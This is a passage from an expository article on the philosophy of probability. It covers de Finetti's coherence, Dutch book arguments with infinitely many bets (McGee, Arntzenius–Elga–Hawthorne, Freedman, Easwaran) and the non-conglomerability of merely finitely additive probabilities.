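Infinitesimal probabilities also break symmetries that hold when each ticket has probability zero. If the even tickets have probability exactly 1/2, moving each up one place gives the odd tickets except ticket 1, whose total probability is $\tfrac12-\tfrac1\alpha$. Timothy Williamson used a similar case against infinitesimals. Let $q$ be the probability that a fair coin lands heads on every toss from the second onwards. The probability that it lands heads on every toss from the first onwards is then $q/2$. Williamson held that these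 probabilities should be equal because each event is an endless run of heads, which requires $q=0$. Benci and colleagues cite Ruth Weintraub's reply that the argument relies on relabelling the tosses, which a defender of infinitesimals already rejects. Matthew Parker examines symmetry arguments of this kind against requiring every possible outcome to have positive probability.

Relabelling the tickets as before still changes the probability of an even ticket from about 1/2 to about 1/4, so infinitesimals do not solve the measure problem. Rounding each probability to the nearest real number gives a merely finitely additive probability that matches limiting frequencies wherever they exist. Benci and colleagues therefore regard de Finetti's treatment of the lottery as equally valid, though they prefer their own. De Finetti knew of the infinitesimal approach and dismissed it as "a useless complication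 of language".

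## Coherence and Dutch books with infinitely many bets

An agent who assigns probability zero to every ticket in an infinite lottery will give away, for each ticket, a bet that pays a dollar if that ticket wins. One ticket will win, so the agent is certain to lose a dollar. De Finetti knew this and still called the agent's beliefs coherent, because he defined coherence using only finite sets of bets. Much of the dispute over countable additivity is about whether this restriction is justified.

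### De Finetti's theorem

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had the idea of testing degrees of belief by looking for sure losses before de Finetti, who turned it into a theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing.

A bet on an event $E$ at price $x$ with stake $S$ brings the agent

$$S\,(1_E-x),$$

where $1_E$ is 1 if $E$ occurs and 0 if it does not. The agent buys a ticket if $S$ is positive and sells one if $S$ is negative. If $x$ is its fair price, it will do either. Its prices are incoherent if some finite set of these bets guarantees a loss of at least some fixed positive amount.

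Suppose $A$ and $B$ exclude each other, and the agent's fair prices are 30 cents for $A$, 40 cents for $B$ and 80 cents for "$A$ or $B$". An opponent sells the agent a ticket on "$A$ or $B$" for 80 cents and buys tickets on $A$ and on $B$ from it for 70 cents in total. The agent is now down 10 cents. If neither event occurs, no more money changes hands. If one of them occurs, the agent collects a dollar on one ticket and pays out a dollar on another, so it loses 10 cents in every case. If its price for "$A$ or $B$" were below 70 cents, the opponent would take the other side of all three bets. The only safe price is 70 cents, the price that finite additivity requires.

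Seidenfeld and colleagues' version of the theorem covers any set of events, finite or infinite. The agent's prices are coherent if and only if some finitely additive probability matches all of them. At matching prices, each bet has an expected gain of zero. The expected gain from finitely many bets is the sum of their individual expected gains, so it is also zero. No finite package of bets can therefore lose at least a cent in every state, because its expected gain would then be minus one cent or worse.

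The theorem extends to called-off bets, in which the agent gets its money back if some condition $F$ fails. The coherent price for a one-dollar bet on $E$ that is called off if $F$ fails is $P(E\mid F)$.

### Why de Finetti counted only finite sets

The sure loss of 10 cents exposes a fault only if an agent who finds each of three bets fair must also find the three together fair. De Finetti called this assumption "rigidity with respect to risk". Howson explains that de Finetti knew it is false of real people. Someone might bet $100 on a coin toss but refuse to make a thousand such bets at once. But the arguments for finite additivity and for the multiplication rule require combining at most three bets, and de Finetti thought the assumption a good enough approximation if the stakes are small.

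De Finetti considered it circular to assume that an infinite package of fair bets is also fair. An agent should find a package fair if its expected gain is zero. To infer that from the fairness of the separate bets, the agent has to assume that the expected gain of the infinite package is the sum of the bets' expected gains. De Finetti objected that we can assume this "only if we know that complete additivity holds", by which he meant countable additivity.

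Howson defended the restriction in 2008 by treating coherence as a kind of logical consistency. On this view, a Dutch book is a symptom of contradictory valuations, such as pricing "$A$ or $B$" at 80 cents directly and at 70 cents by way of its parts. In first-order logic, a set of sentences is inconsistent only if some finite part of it is. Any finite number of the sentences "some number wins", "0 does not win", "1 does not win", and so on can be true together, so the whole list is consistent in first-order logic, even if we add every first-order truth of arithmetic. The list is true in structures that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. An agent who is certain of every sentence on the list is in the position of de Finetti's lottery player, and its beliefs are coherent by de Finetti's definition, just as the sentences are consistent in first-order logic.

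The analogy changes with the choice of logic. Some logics allow infinitely long conjunctions and let one infer "$A_1$ and $A_2$ and $A_3$ and …" from its infinitely many parts. In the lottery, all the parts can have probability 1 while the conjunction has probability 0. In a posthumous 2024 paper, Howson argued that certainty should carry over from premises to conclusions even in such inferences. He proposed a rule that the conjunction of countably many propositions of probability 1 must also have probability 1. This rule forbids the fair lottery and the delayed-signal example.

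Howson's rule is weaker than countable additivity. Suppose an agent gives ticket $n$ probability $\tfrac12\cdot2^{-n}$, for $n=1,2,3,\dots$, and adds the remaining $\tfrac12$ to the probability of every set in a free ultrafilter. Every ticket has positive probability, so the only event with probability 1 is the set of all tickets, and the agent cannot break the rule. But the probabilities of the tickets add up to only $\tfrac12$. Howson left open whether to adopt full countable additivity. He thought assuming rigidity for infinite packages was little more questionable, if at all, than the finite Dutch book arguments that many philosophers accept.

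### Accuracy instead of bets

De Finetti came to prefer a criterion without bets, because people who name betting prices may have strategic reasons to misstate them. Under this criterion, the agent makes a forecast for each event and receives a penalty equal to the square of its error, so a forecast of $x$ for $E$ gives a penalty of $(1-x)^2$ if $E$ occurs and $x^2$ if it does not. If an agent forecasts 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, its total penalty is $0.16+0.36=0.52$ whether or not it rains, while forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 would have given 0.50. De Finetti proved that forecasts are coherent if and only if no rival forecasts for the same events have a smaller total penalty in every state.

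In a lottery with $N$ tickets, an agent that forecasts 0 for every ticket pays a penalty of 1, because it is wrong about the winner. A rival that forecasts $1/N$ for every ticket always pays $1-1/N$. The rival's advantage shrinks as $N$ grows, and with infinitely many tickets no rival has an advantage in every state. If a rival forecasts $r_i$ for ticket $i$ and ticket $k$ wins, its penalty is

$$1-2r_k+\sum_i r_i^2.$$

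The rival beats the agent whichever ticket wins only if every $r_k$ is greater than half the sum of the squares of all the rival's forecasts. If this sum is finite, the $r_k$ tend to zero, so only finitely many of them can be large enough. If it is infinite, the rival's penalty is infinite too. So no rival can be sure of beating an agent who forecasts 0 for every ticket, even though that agent loses a dollar if it bets on all the tickets.

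Seidenfeld and colleagues report a result that Mark Schervish and others published in 2014. Finitely additive forecasts for countably many events avoid sure loss under any strictly proper scoring rule, a penalty that gives agents a reason to forecast exactly what they believe. The result does not extend to countably many conditional forecasts if the probabilities violate conglomerability, which the next section covers.

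Accuracy arguments therefore support finite additivity, but Howson, citing the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, notes that they need an additional assumption to reach countable additivity. The assumption has to concern limits. For finitely many events, the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of perfect forecasts, where the perfect forecast for a state gives 1 to every event that is true in that state and 0 to every other event. With infinitely many events, de Finetti's definition also admits limits of such averages, taken one event at a time. If we average the perfect forecasts for the $n$ states in which one of the first $n$ tickets wins, each of these tickets gets $1/n$. As $n$ grows, the forecast for any given ticket tends to 0, as in the fair lottery.

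One could instead require the averages to come close to the agent's forecasts for all events at once. This excludes the fair lottery, since each average gives probability 1 to some finite set of tickets and the lottery gives every finite set probability 0. But it also excludes the uniform distribution over the points between 0 and 1, for the same reason. An accuracy argument for countable additivity needs a condition on limits that excludes the lottery but not the uniform distribution.

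### The countable book

The Dutch book for countable additivity repeats the one for finite additivity with infinitely many tickets. In the version that Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out, an event $A$ is the union of mutually exclusive events $A_1,A_2,\dots$. The agent's probability for $A$ is $p$, and its probability for $A_i$ is $p_i$. If these probabilities violate countable additivity, the difference

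$$d=p-(p_1+p_2+\cdots)$$

is positive. The agent buys a one-dollar ticket on $A$ for $p$ and sells a one-dollar ticket on every $A_i$ for $p_i$, which leaves it down $d$. If $A$ does not occur, no ticket pays. If $A$ occurs, then exactly one $A_i$ occurs, and the dollar the agent collects on $A$ goes to the holder of that ticket. The agent loses $d$ whatever happens.

In the fair lottery, $p=1$ and every $p_i$ is 0, so $d=1$. In the delayed-signal example, the agent pays a dollar for a ticket on "a signal comes at some step" and gives away tickets on "the first signal comes at step 1", "at step 2" and so on. It loses a dollar whether or not the signal comes. The agent that mixes the delayed-signal probability half and half with a fair coin loses 50 cents, because its probabilities for the individual steps add up to one half less than its probability that a signal comes at some step.

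Ernest Adams published an argument of this kind in 1962, and Jon Williamson published another in 1999. Countably additive agents are immune to the Dutch book, and Howson notes that they are immune to every countable book in which only a finite sum changes hands.

### McGee's book against a countably additive agent

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee devised a series of bets on a fair coin that together guarantee a loss for an agent whose beliefs are countably additive. Lopez-Wild gives the stakes in pounds. The columns below show the toss on which the coin first lands tails.

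| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Bet 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3/2 − 1/2 = 1 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 | −2 + 3 = 1 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 | −3 + 4 = 1 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | +80 | −4 + 5 = 1 |
| Bet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 | −5 + 6 = 1 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The agent loses £1 on bet 1 if the first toss is heads, and wins £192 on bet 5 if the first tails comes on toss 5. Each bet has an expected gain of £1, so the agent should want to take it. But for every bet after the first, an equal loss on the next bet cancels the prize, and an agent who takes all the bets ends up £1 poorer. If the coin never lands tails, the agent loses £1 on bet 1 and the other bets are void.

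After $n$ bets, the agent is down £1 unless the first tails comes on toss $n$, in which case it is ahead by $(n+1)2^n-1$ pounds. After ten bets, for example, it has one chance in 1,024 of being £11,263 ahead. The expected gain after $n$ bets is £$n$, and it comes entirely from a prize that grows and becomes less likely with each bet. If the agent takes all infinitely many bets, there is no prize, and it loses £1 however the coin lands.

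McGee concluded that if an agent faces infinitely many bets and there is no upper limit on how much it can value an outcome, "no rational plan of action is available". In a 2020 book, Pettigrew used the example against the Dutch book argument for countable additivity. If an agent with ordinary beliefs about a fair coin can lose to an infinite set of bets, losing to such a set does not show that an agent is irrational.

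### Infinitely many choices

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue more generally that Dutch book arguments have no force when the number of bets is infinite. Their main example involves no probabilities.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take any of them. She eats whatever she takes, and God expels her from the Garden if and only if she takes infinitely many pieces. She cares most about staying and next about eating as much apple as possible. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1. If she takes finitely many others, she can add piece 1 and still stay, and if she takes infinitely many others, God will expel her anyway, so she may as well have the extra piece. The same reasoning applies to every piece, but taking them all leaves her worse off than taking none.

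With finitely many options, the reasoning would be sound. If you have finitely many outfits, at least one is the best. If your green trousers improve every outfit, the best outfit must include them, since otherwise you could improve it by changing trousers. But Eve has no best option, because taking finitely many pieces is better than taking infinitely many, and whatever finite number she takes, taking one more would be better. She should choose among whole sets of pieces, and she need not choose a set just because each piece is worth adding on its own.

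Arntzenius and colleagues apply this to the infinite lottery. God will choose one of infinitely many planets, and the angel Gabriel thinks them all equally likely. For each $n$, Satan offers to pay Gabriel $1/2^n$ dollars if God does not choose planet $n$, and asks for two dollars if God does. Gabriel finds every bet favourable, because he stands to gain a positive amount and has at most an infinitesimal chance of losing. If he takes them all and God chooses planet $k$, he wins $1-1/2^k$ dollars and loses two, for a net loss of more than a dollar. Arntzenius and colleagues say that he should consider the whole package and turn it down. He does well to accept any finite number of the bets, and the more the better. Arntzenius and colleagues therefore reject the principle that an agent who finds each bet in a package favourable must find the package favourable.

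They also point out that infinite collections of people can get richer by trading among themselves. Suppose friends are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each friend $n$ from 1 onwards gives $n$ dollars to friend $n-1$. Friend 5, for example, gives away five dollars and receives six. Everyone gains a dollar, though no money has come in from outside. If this can happen with transfers that involve no uncertainty, we should not be surprised that infinitely many bets can each be good but bad together.

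Eve's choice resembles Gabriel's in that the value of each finite set is no guide to the value of the whole. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern, in which a series of choices leads to a limit whose utility is far below the limit of their utilities. But Eve's drop in utility comes from God's penalty for greed, and she cannot remove it by changing her beliefs. Gabriel's payoffs simply add up, and none of his finite packages can win or lose more than two dollars. He values the first $n$ bets at almost a dollar and the complete package at less than minus a dollar only because he gives every planet a zero or infinitesimal probability. A countably additive agent would find some of the bets unfavourable. For example, an agent who gives Earth a probability of one in a million would refuse the bet on Earth if its number were 30, because the possible gain is less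 than a millionth of a dollar.

Gabriel can avoid the loss by refusing the whole package if the offers all come at once. If they come one at a time, he may be unable to stop himself from accepting each one. Arntzenius and colleagues think that an agent in this position can be rational and still suffer the loss, because it cannot bind its future self. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and suggests rejecting the defence. A later section covers sure losses from bets made over time.

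### Freedman's theorem and packages with bounded payoffs

McGee's bets require prizes of unlimited size, but the countable book does not. According to Lopez-Wild, the statistician David Freedman used this difference in lecture notes from 2003. Freedman counted an infinite series of fair bets as a single bet if the running total after $n$ bets approaches a limit in every state, and if the agent's running gain or loss never exceeds some fixed amount $L$ in any state at any stage. With these infinite bets included, an agent is open to a Dutch book unless its probabilities are countably additive.

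The countable book satisfies both conditions. Let $R_n$ again be what remains of $A$ after removing $A_1,\dots,A_n$. Once the agent has bought its ticket on $A$ and sold the first $n$ parts, its net gain is

$$1_{R_n}-P(R_n),$$

which is what it would gain from a single fair bet on $R_n$. This lies between −1 and 1. Every state eventually drops out of $R_n$, so $1_{R_n}$ tends to 0 in each state while $P(R_n)$ tends to $d$. The total is therefore $-d$ in every state. McGee's series violates the second condition because its running totals have no upper bound.

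A bounded series of fair bets cannot make a countably additive agent lose in every state. This follows from the *dominated convergence theorem*, which implies that if the running total of a series of payoffs has a limit in every state and stays within fixed bounds, its expected value approaches the expected value of the limit. The total expected gain from such a series of fair bets is therefore zero, which would be impossible if the agent lost in every state.

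Lopez-Wild's argument starts from this theorem. Lopez-Wild calls an infinite bet *mean-convergent* if the expected gains of its finite parts approach the expected gain of the whole. McGee's bets are not mean-convergent, since the expected gains of their finite parts are 1, 2, 3, … and the whole is worth −1. Lopez-Wild claims that an agent is vulnerable to a mean-convergent Dutch book if and only if its probabilities are not countably additive. An agent can avoid sure losses from mean-convergent bets, so it is irrational if it is vulnerable to them. Sure losses from other infinite bets are, as Pettigrew says, no sign of irrationality, because they are unavoidable.

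The countable book is not mean-convergent under the agent's own probabilities. The package of bets up to stage $n$ has an expected gain of $P(R_n)-P(R_n)=0$ for every $n$. These expected gains do not converge to $-d$, the expected gain of the whole package, which loses $d$ in every state. Lopez-Wild infers mean convergence from the bounds on the payoffs by the dominated convergence theorem, but that theorem holds only for countably additive probabilities, so applying it to this agent assumes what the argument is meant to prove.

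No other construction of the book can guarantee a loss of some fixed size either, if the total gain converges in mean. Fair bets have an expected gain of zero at every finite stage, so their mean-convergent total also has an expected gain of zero. A total that loses at least a cent in every state would have a negative expected gain.

Mean-convergent books do exist if the loss may be arbitrarily small. In the fair lottery, suppose the agent gives away, for every $i$, a ticket that pays $1/i$ dollars if number $i$ wins. If number $k$ wins, the agent loses $1/k$ dollars. For any positive amount, only finitely many numbers would make it lose more than that, and together they have probability zero, so its expected loss is zero. The package is mean-convergent, and the agent loses in every state. De Finetti's definition does not count losses of this kind. The agent can avoid a sure loss by asking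 for any positive payment for the package, since it would then make a profit on all but finitely many numbers.

Even this book does not work against every violation of countable additivity. It fails against the earlier agent, which gives ticket $n$ probability $\tfrac12\cdot2^{-n}$ and spreads the rest of its belief by an ultrafilter. Because ticket 1 has probability at least a quarter, any package that loses money in every state has a negative expected gain, so no mean-convergent series of fair bets can produce one.

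The argument therefore has to return to Freedman's condition, which depends only on the payoffs and not on anyone's expectations. The theorem is correct if bounded payoffs replace mean convergence. A merely finitely additive agent is open to a sure loss from a bounded series of bets, each of which it considers fair, and a countably additive agent is not. The argument must still show that such a loss is a sign of irrationality, and one might try to do this by arguing that bounded limits of fair bets must be fair.

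An agent whose beliefs are only finitely additive has no reason to accept this. The bets on $R_n$ are fair, and they approach a certain loss of $\lim P(R_n)$. Calling this limit fair means requiring that $P(R_n)$ tend to zero. That requirement is Kolmogorov's continuity axiom, which amounts to countable additivity, so de Finetti's charge of circularity also applies to the bounded argument.

Lopez-Wild's appeal to avoidable losses does not need this premise, because it relies only on the principle that an agent should not have beliefs that expose it to a sure loss if other beliefs would not. But an agent can also avoid the loss by keeping its beliefs and refusing infinite packages of bets that lose money, as Arntzenius and colleagues recommend. Lopez-Wild defends the restriction to limited payoffs by observing that any real betting scenario involves a fixed amount of cash. But real betting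 scenarios also involve only finitely many bets, which cannot expose de Finetti's agent to a sure loss.

The appeal to avoidable losses may also rule out too much. Suppose an agent has a uniform distribution over the points between 0 and 1, so that its fair price for a ticket on any one point is zero. If it gives away a one-dollar ticket on every point, it is certain to lose a dollar. It could avoid this loss by putting all its belief on countably many points, with probabilities that add to 1. Such beliefs are *fully additive*, meaning that the sum rule holds for every collection of exclusive events, however large. Stewart and Nielsen (2021) press this objection to coherence arguments for countable additivity in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle*. Hardly anyone wants to forbid the uniform distribution, so a defender of countable additivity has to explain why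 a sure loss from countably many bets shows that beliefs are irrational when a sure loss from uncountably many does not.

### Strictly favourable bets

Easwaran's *Why Countable Additivity?* (2013) offers such an explanation, building on an idea of Brian Skyrms. An agent who gives away a ticket on a number with probability zero receives nothing and might lose a dollar, so it may well refuse even if zero is its fair price. Easwaran therefore assumes only that the agent accepts bets at prices strictly better than fair. The opponent can make this bonus as small as it likes. As in Williamson's argument, only a finite amount of money may change hands in the initial buying and selling.

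An opponent can pay the agent a bonus on each of countably many bets and still keep the total bonus small. Suppose that exactly one of $A_1,A_2,\dots$ must occur and that the agent's probabilities $p_1,p_2,\dots$ for them add up to $1-d$, where $d>0$. The opponent buys a one-dollar ticket on each $A_i$ for $p_i+d/3^i$, which is $d/3^i$ more than the agent thinks the ticket is worth. Since $\tfrac13+\tfrac19+\tfrac1{27}+\cdots=\tfrac12$, the agent receives $1-d+d/2=1-d/2$ in total. It has to pay out a dollar on the winning ticket, so it loses $d/2$. In the fair lottery, every $p_i$ is 0 and $d=1$, so the agent sells the tickets for 1/3, 1/9, 1/27, … of a dollar and loses 50 cents overall, although it considers each sale pure profit.

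Uncountably many positive bonuses always have an infinite total. Every positive bonus is larger than $1/m$ for some whole number $m$. If only finitely many bonuses were larger than $1/m$ for each $m$, we could list them all by taking those above 1, then the others above 1/2, then the others above 1/3, and so on, and there would be only countably many. So for some $m$, infinitely many bonuses are larger than $1/m$, and their total is infinite. The opponent therefore cannot buy a ticket on every point between 0 and 1 without paying the agent an infinite sum. If it buys tickets on only countably many points, the true point may be one of the others, and then the agent keeps the money. Easwaran proves that strictly favourable bets of this kind yield a Dutch book against every violation of countable additivity and none against a countably additive agent.

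Seidenfeld and colleagues do not see why an agent must accept infinitely many strictly favourable bets but need not accept infinitely many fair ones. There is a reason to distinguish the two for a single bet. In the version of the argument that Pettigrew and Lopez-Wild use, rationality permits an agent to take a bet at the fair price and requires it to take one at a better price. An agent does nothing wrong by declining a fair bet, because it is indifferent to it, but an agent that declines a strictly favourable bet passes up something it prefers.

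But this reason concerns bets taken singly. After selling the first $n$ lottery tickets at Easwaran's prices, the agent values its position at $\tfrac12(1-3^{-n})$ dollars, which rises towards 50 cents, but it values the complete set of sales at minus 50 cents. It is in the same position as Gabriel, and preferring each further sale does not commit it to making all of them. The bonuses explain why a betting argument can stop at countable additivity, provided that infinite packages of bets count, but de Finetti objected to counting them.

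Seidenfeld and colleagues also deny that the argument stops there once it includes called-off bets. Suppose a dart lands at random on a board, and an agent thinks it has a probability of 1/3 of landing in a region $R$. Someone has divided the whole board into infinitely many thin pieces in such a way that, given any one piece, the agent's probability for $R$ is 2/3. Arntzenius and colleagues show that divisions with this kind of mismatch exist even for countably additive agents, if the agent has probabilities conditional on null events. They offer the agent one bet that costs three dollars if the dart is in $R$ and pays two dollars otherwise, which has an expected gain of

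$$\tfrac23\cdot2-\tfrac13\cdot3=\tfrac13.$$

For each piece, they add a bet that pays two dollars if the dart is in $R$ and costs three dollars otherwise, and that is called off unless the dart lands in that piece. Given that the dart lands there, this bet also has an expected gain of 1/3. Wherever the dart lands, exactly one of these added bets is in force. The agent therefore wins two dollars on one bet and loses three on another, whether or not the dart is in $R$, for a net loss of one dollar.

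Easwaran's bonuses do not prevent this Dutch book, because the agent collects a bonus only on a bet that is in force. There may be uncountably many called-off bets, but only one of them pays its bonus. Seidenfeld and colleagues cite a theorem that every probability that is countably but not fully additive has a division of this kind. The argument therefore leads to full additivity if infinite packages of favourable called-off bets count.

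The theorem relies on a theory in which an agent can have probabilities conditional on any possible event, including individual null events such as the dart landing in a particular thin piece. Kolmogorov's standard theory defines such probabilities differently and avoids the mismatch. Stewart and Nielsen describe the choice as a trade-off, because Kolmogorov's theory has its own anomalies, including cases in which the conditional probabilities it requires do not exist. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that Kolmogorov's theory defines these probabilities only for countably additive agents, so Easwaran cannot rely on it against someone who doubts that beliefs must be countably additive.

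## Non-conglomerability: when every answer points one way and the overall belief does not

The dartboard bets at the end of the previous section work because the agent gives the region $R$ a higher probability given each thin piece of the board than it does overall. In 1930 de Finetti discovered that merely finitely additive beliefs can have the same mismatch when there are only countably many pieces.

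A *partition* is a collection of events, its *cells*, exactly one of which must occur. The possible answers to a question form a partition. An agent's probabilities are *conglomerable* in a partition if every event $A$ satisfies

$$\inf_h P(A\mid h)\;\le\;P(A)\;\le\;\sup_h P(A\mid h),$$

where $h$ ranges over the cells. If $A$ has a probability of at least 0.9 given every possible answer, for example, it must have a probability of at least 0.9 already.

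Every agent meets this condition when there are finitely many cells. $P(A)$ is then the sum of the terms $P(A\mid h)P(h)$. This sum is a weighted average of the conditional probabilities, so it lies within their range. Countable additivity extends the argument to countably many cells. Without it, the weights $P(h)$ can add up to less than 1, so the argument can fail.

### A coin and a lottery

Suppose a fair coin lands heads or tails, and let $A$ be heads. After heads, a random process picks a number $n=1,2,3,\dots$ with probability $2^{-n}$. After tails, the number comes from a fair infinite lottery. Lester Dubins sent de Finetti this example, which Howson discusses at length. The probability of $A$ is 1/2, but for every $n$

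$$P(A\mid n)=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot2^{-n}}{\tfrac12\cdot2^{-n}+\tfrac12\cdot0}=1.$$

Every number has a positive probability, so the ordinary ratio formula applies throughout. The agent gives heads probability 1/2, yet heads is certain given any number that could come up. The probabilities of the individual numbers add up to only 1/2, because the 1/2 assigned to tails adds nothing to the probability of any particular number.

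Even if heads has only one chance in a million, $P(A\mid n)$ is still 1. So agents who disagree about the coin's bias, with probabilities for heads anywhere from 1 to 99 percent, would all give heads probability 1 given any number. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies this kind of narrowing and finds that it can happen in every cell of a countable partition when beliefs are merely finitely additive.

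The effect disappears if the agent reads the number from a three-digit display that shows "overflow" for anything above 999. Overflow has a probability just over 1/2, and given overflow, heads is almost impossible. There are now finitely many cells, and the weighted average of the probabilities of heads across them equals the overall probability of heads. A longer display only raises the number at which overflow begins. The agent's beliefs fail to be conglomerable only if the display can show every number, however large.

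The beliefs of the earlier agent, which mixes the delayed-signal probability equally with a fair coin, have the same structure. For every $k$, the agent is certain that the observations are fair tosses given that the first 1 comes at step $k$. At any fixed step, however, its possible evidence forms a finite partition, and a long run of 0s strongly favours the delayed signal.

*The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1984) credits Paul Lévy with an example in which, unlike in those above, one cannot hope to repair the agent by changing its overall probability. In one version, a fair coin decides how to pick two numbers. After heads, the first number is $i$ with probability $2^{-i}$ and the second comes from a fair infinite lottery. After tails, the two methods are swapped. Let $E$ be the event that the second number is larger.

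Given any value of the first number, the agent is certain of heads, and so certain that the second number comes from the lottery and is larger. Given any value of the second number, the agent is certain of tails and, by the same reasoning, certain that the first number is larger. So $E$ has probability 1 given each first number and 0 given each second number, and no value of $P(E)$ matches both.

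### The theorem of 1984

Schervish and colleagues proved that such failures are unavoidable, and they measured their size. They start from a result of Kōsaku Yosida and Edwin Hewitt, by which every finitely additive probability is a mixture

$$P=(1-\beta)P_C+\beta P_D$$

of a countably additive part $P_C$ and a *purely finitely additive* part $P_D$. The second term means that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, one can divide the states into countably many cells whose probabilities under $P_D$ add up to less than $\varepsilon$. The weight $\beta$ is unique. It is 1 for the fair infinite lottery and 1/2 for the coin and lottery.

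The theorem has two cases:

- Suppose the events form a σ-field, which means that complements and countable unions of events are also events. Suppose also that $\beta>0$ and that $P$ takes infinitely many values. Then for every $\varepsilon>0$ there are an event $E$ and a countable partition such that $P(E)-P(E\mid h)>\beta-\varepsilon$ in every cell $h$.
- If $P$ takes only finitely many values, the same conclusion holds provided that every set of states is an event and that the agent has consistent conditional probabilities given null events.

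The gap cannot exceed $\beta$. Suppose $P(E\mid h_i)<P(E)-b$ in every cell. Multiplying by $P(h_i)$ and summing shows that the probabilities of the events "$E$ and $h_i$" add up to at most $P(E)-b$. Together with the complement of $E$, these events form a countable partition, whose probabilities therefore sum to at most $1-b$. But the probabilities in any countable partition sum to at least $1-\beta$, because those from the countably additive part sum to its full weight. Hence $b\le\beta$. In the coin and lottery example, tails has probability 1/2 overall and 0 given every number, so the gap equals $\beta$.

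To prove that gaps close to $\beta$ exist, Schervish and colleagues use the fact that an event's probability can far exceed the sum of the probabilities of its countably many parts. They find an event $E$ with probability close to $\beta$ whose parts have probabilities that add up to very little. Outside $E$, they find infinitely many exclusive events of positive probability whose probabilities add up to at least $2m$ times as much. They divide all these pieces among cells, with finitely many of each kind in each cell, so that in every cell the pieces outside $E$ are together at least $m$ times as probable as the pieces of $E$. The conditional probability of $E$ is therefore below $1/m$ in every cell.

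This construction requires infinitely many mutually exclusive events of positive probability. An agent whose probabilities take only finitely many values cannot have infinitely many such events, which is why the theorem needs its second case.

### Conditioning on null events

For example, an agent whose beliefs come from a free ultrafilter gives every event probability 0 or 1. If every cell of a partition has probability 0, the ratio formula gives $0/0$ for each conditional probability, so conglomerability over that partition is undefined.

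Dubins (1975), in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations*, treats conditional probability as basic. A *full conditional probability* assigns a value to $P(A\mid B)$ for every nonempty $B$. For each $B$ the values must be finitely additive, with $P(B\mid B)=1$, and they must obey the product rule

$$P(A\cap B\mid C)=P(A\mid B\cap C)\,P(B\mid C)$$

whenever $B$ and $C$ overlap. Every finitely additive probability extends to one of these. The extension is generally not unique, as *Envelopes of conditional probabilities extending a strategy and a prior probability* (2016) notes for the case in which the agent has already chosen its conditional probabilities in one partition.

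An agent facing a fair infinite lottery can now treat the tickets in any finite group as equally likely, given that one of them wins. Suppose it gives the even tickets a total probability of 1/2, and all the tickets are sorted into groups of one even and two odd: {2, 1, 3}, {4, 5, 7}, {6, 9, 11} and so on. Given that the winning ticket is in any particular group, the probability that it is even is 1/3, although the overall probability is 1/2. With groups of two even tickets and one odd, the conditional probability would be 2/3. In general, as *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) sets out, groups with $h$ tickets of one kind and $k$ of the other give the first kind a probability of $h/(h+k)$. This failure of conglomerability is a form of the renumbering problem from the section on lotteries.

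The agent could avoid this failure by treating the tickets within a group unequally. If every cell of a partition has probability zero, the product rule does not constrain how the agent does this, as Berti, Miranda and Rigo (2017) explain in *Basic ideas underlying conglomerability and disintegrability*. Schervish and colleagues show that some purely finitely additive probabilities can be given conditional probabilities that make them conglomerable in any finite set of partitions chosen in advance. But the theorem holds for every consistent choice of conditional probabilities, so other countable partitions will have gaps close to $\beta$.

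### Must beliefs be conglomerable?

On a σ-field, a probability is conglomerable in every countable partition if and only if it is countably additive. Anyone who thinks rational belief must be conglomerable in this sense has to accept countable additivity.

The premise is sharply disputed. *What is the plausibility of probability?* (2015) calls non-conglomerability absurd, both at first sight and after considerable reflection. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* disagrees, because some quite natural assessments, such as the one about even tickets, are consistent but not conglomerable. Among theories of imprecise probability, which represent belief by ranges of numbers, Peter Walley's requires conglomerability but Peter Williams's does not.

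One argument for the premise is that if an agent knows its probability for $A$ will rise whatever it learns, that probability must be too low now. Howson finds this argument very hard to resist, but it assumes that $P(A\mid n)$ is the belief the agent will have after learning $n$. De Finetti introduced conditional probability in roughly this way but warned readers against accepting the explanation too hastily. By itself, $P(A\mid n)$ is the price of a bet that is called off unless the number is $n$.

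Another argument uses called-off bets to turn any failure of conglomerability into a sure loss, by the same method as in the dartboard example. But the agent has to accept infinitely many bets in advance, so de Finetti's objection to infinite packages applies here too.

The argument about future beliefs, even if accepted, applies only to partitions whose cells the agent might learn. An agent that makes one of finitely many observations at each step faces a finite partition at every fixed time, and its beliefs are conglomerable on that partition whatever it believes about the infinite future. Conglomerability can fail for such an agent only if it waits for an answer with no limit on the delay, as with the first 1 in the delayed-signal case. The theorem guarantees that conglomerability fails on some partition, but not that any experiment corresponds to that partition. The premise yields full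 countable additivity only if it covers every countable partition, including those that no agent could ever use.

### Uncountable partitions

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane later extended their theorem in *Nonconglomerability for countably additive measures that are not κ-additive* (2016). If a probability violates the sum rule for some uncountable number $\kappa$ of exclusive events, then its conditional probabilities, in Dubins's sense, fail to be conglomerable in some partition with at most $\kappa$ cells. The theorem assumes that there are enough events for the construction and that $\kappa$ is not *weakly inaccessible*, a kind of infinity so large that standard set theory cannot prove it exists. Countably additive agents who spread their belief evenly over a continuum therefore face non-conglomerability, as de Finetti's agents do.

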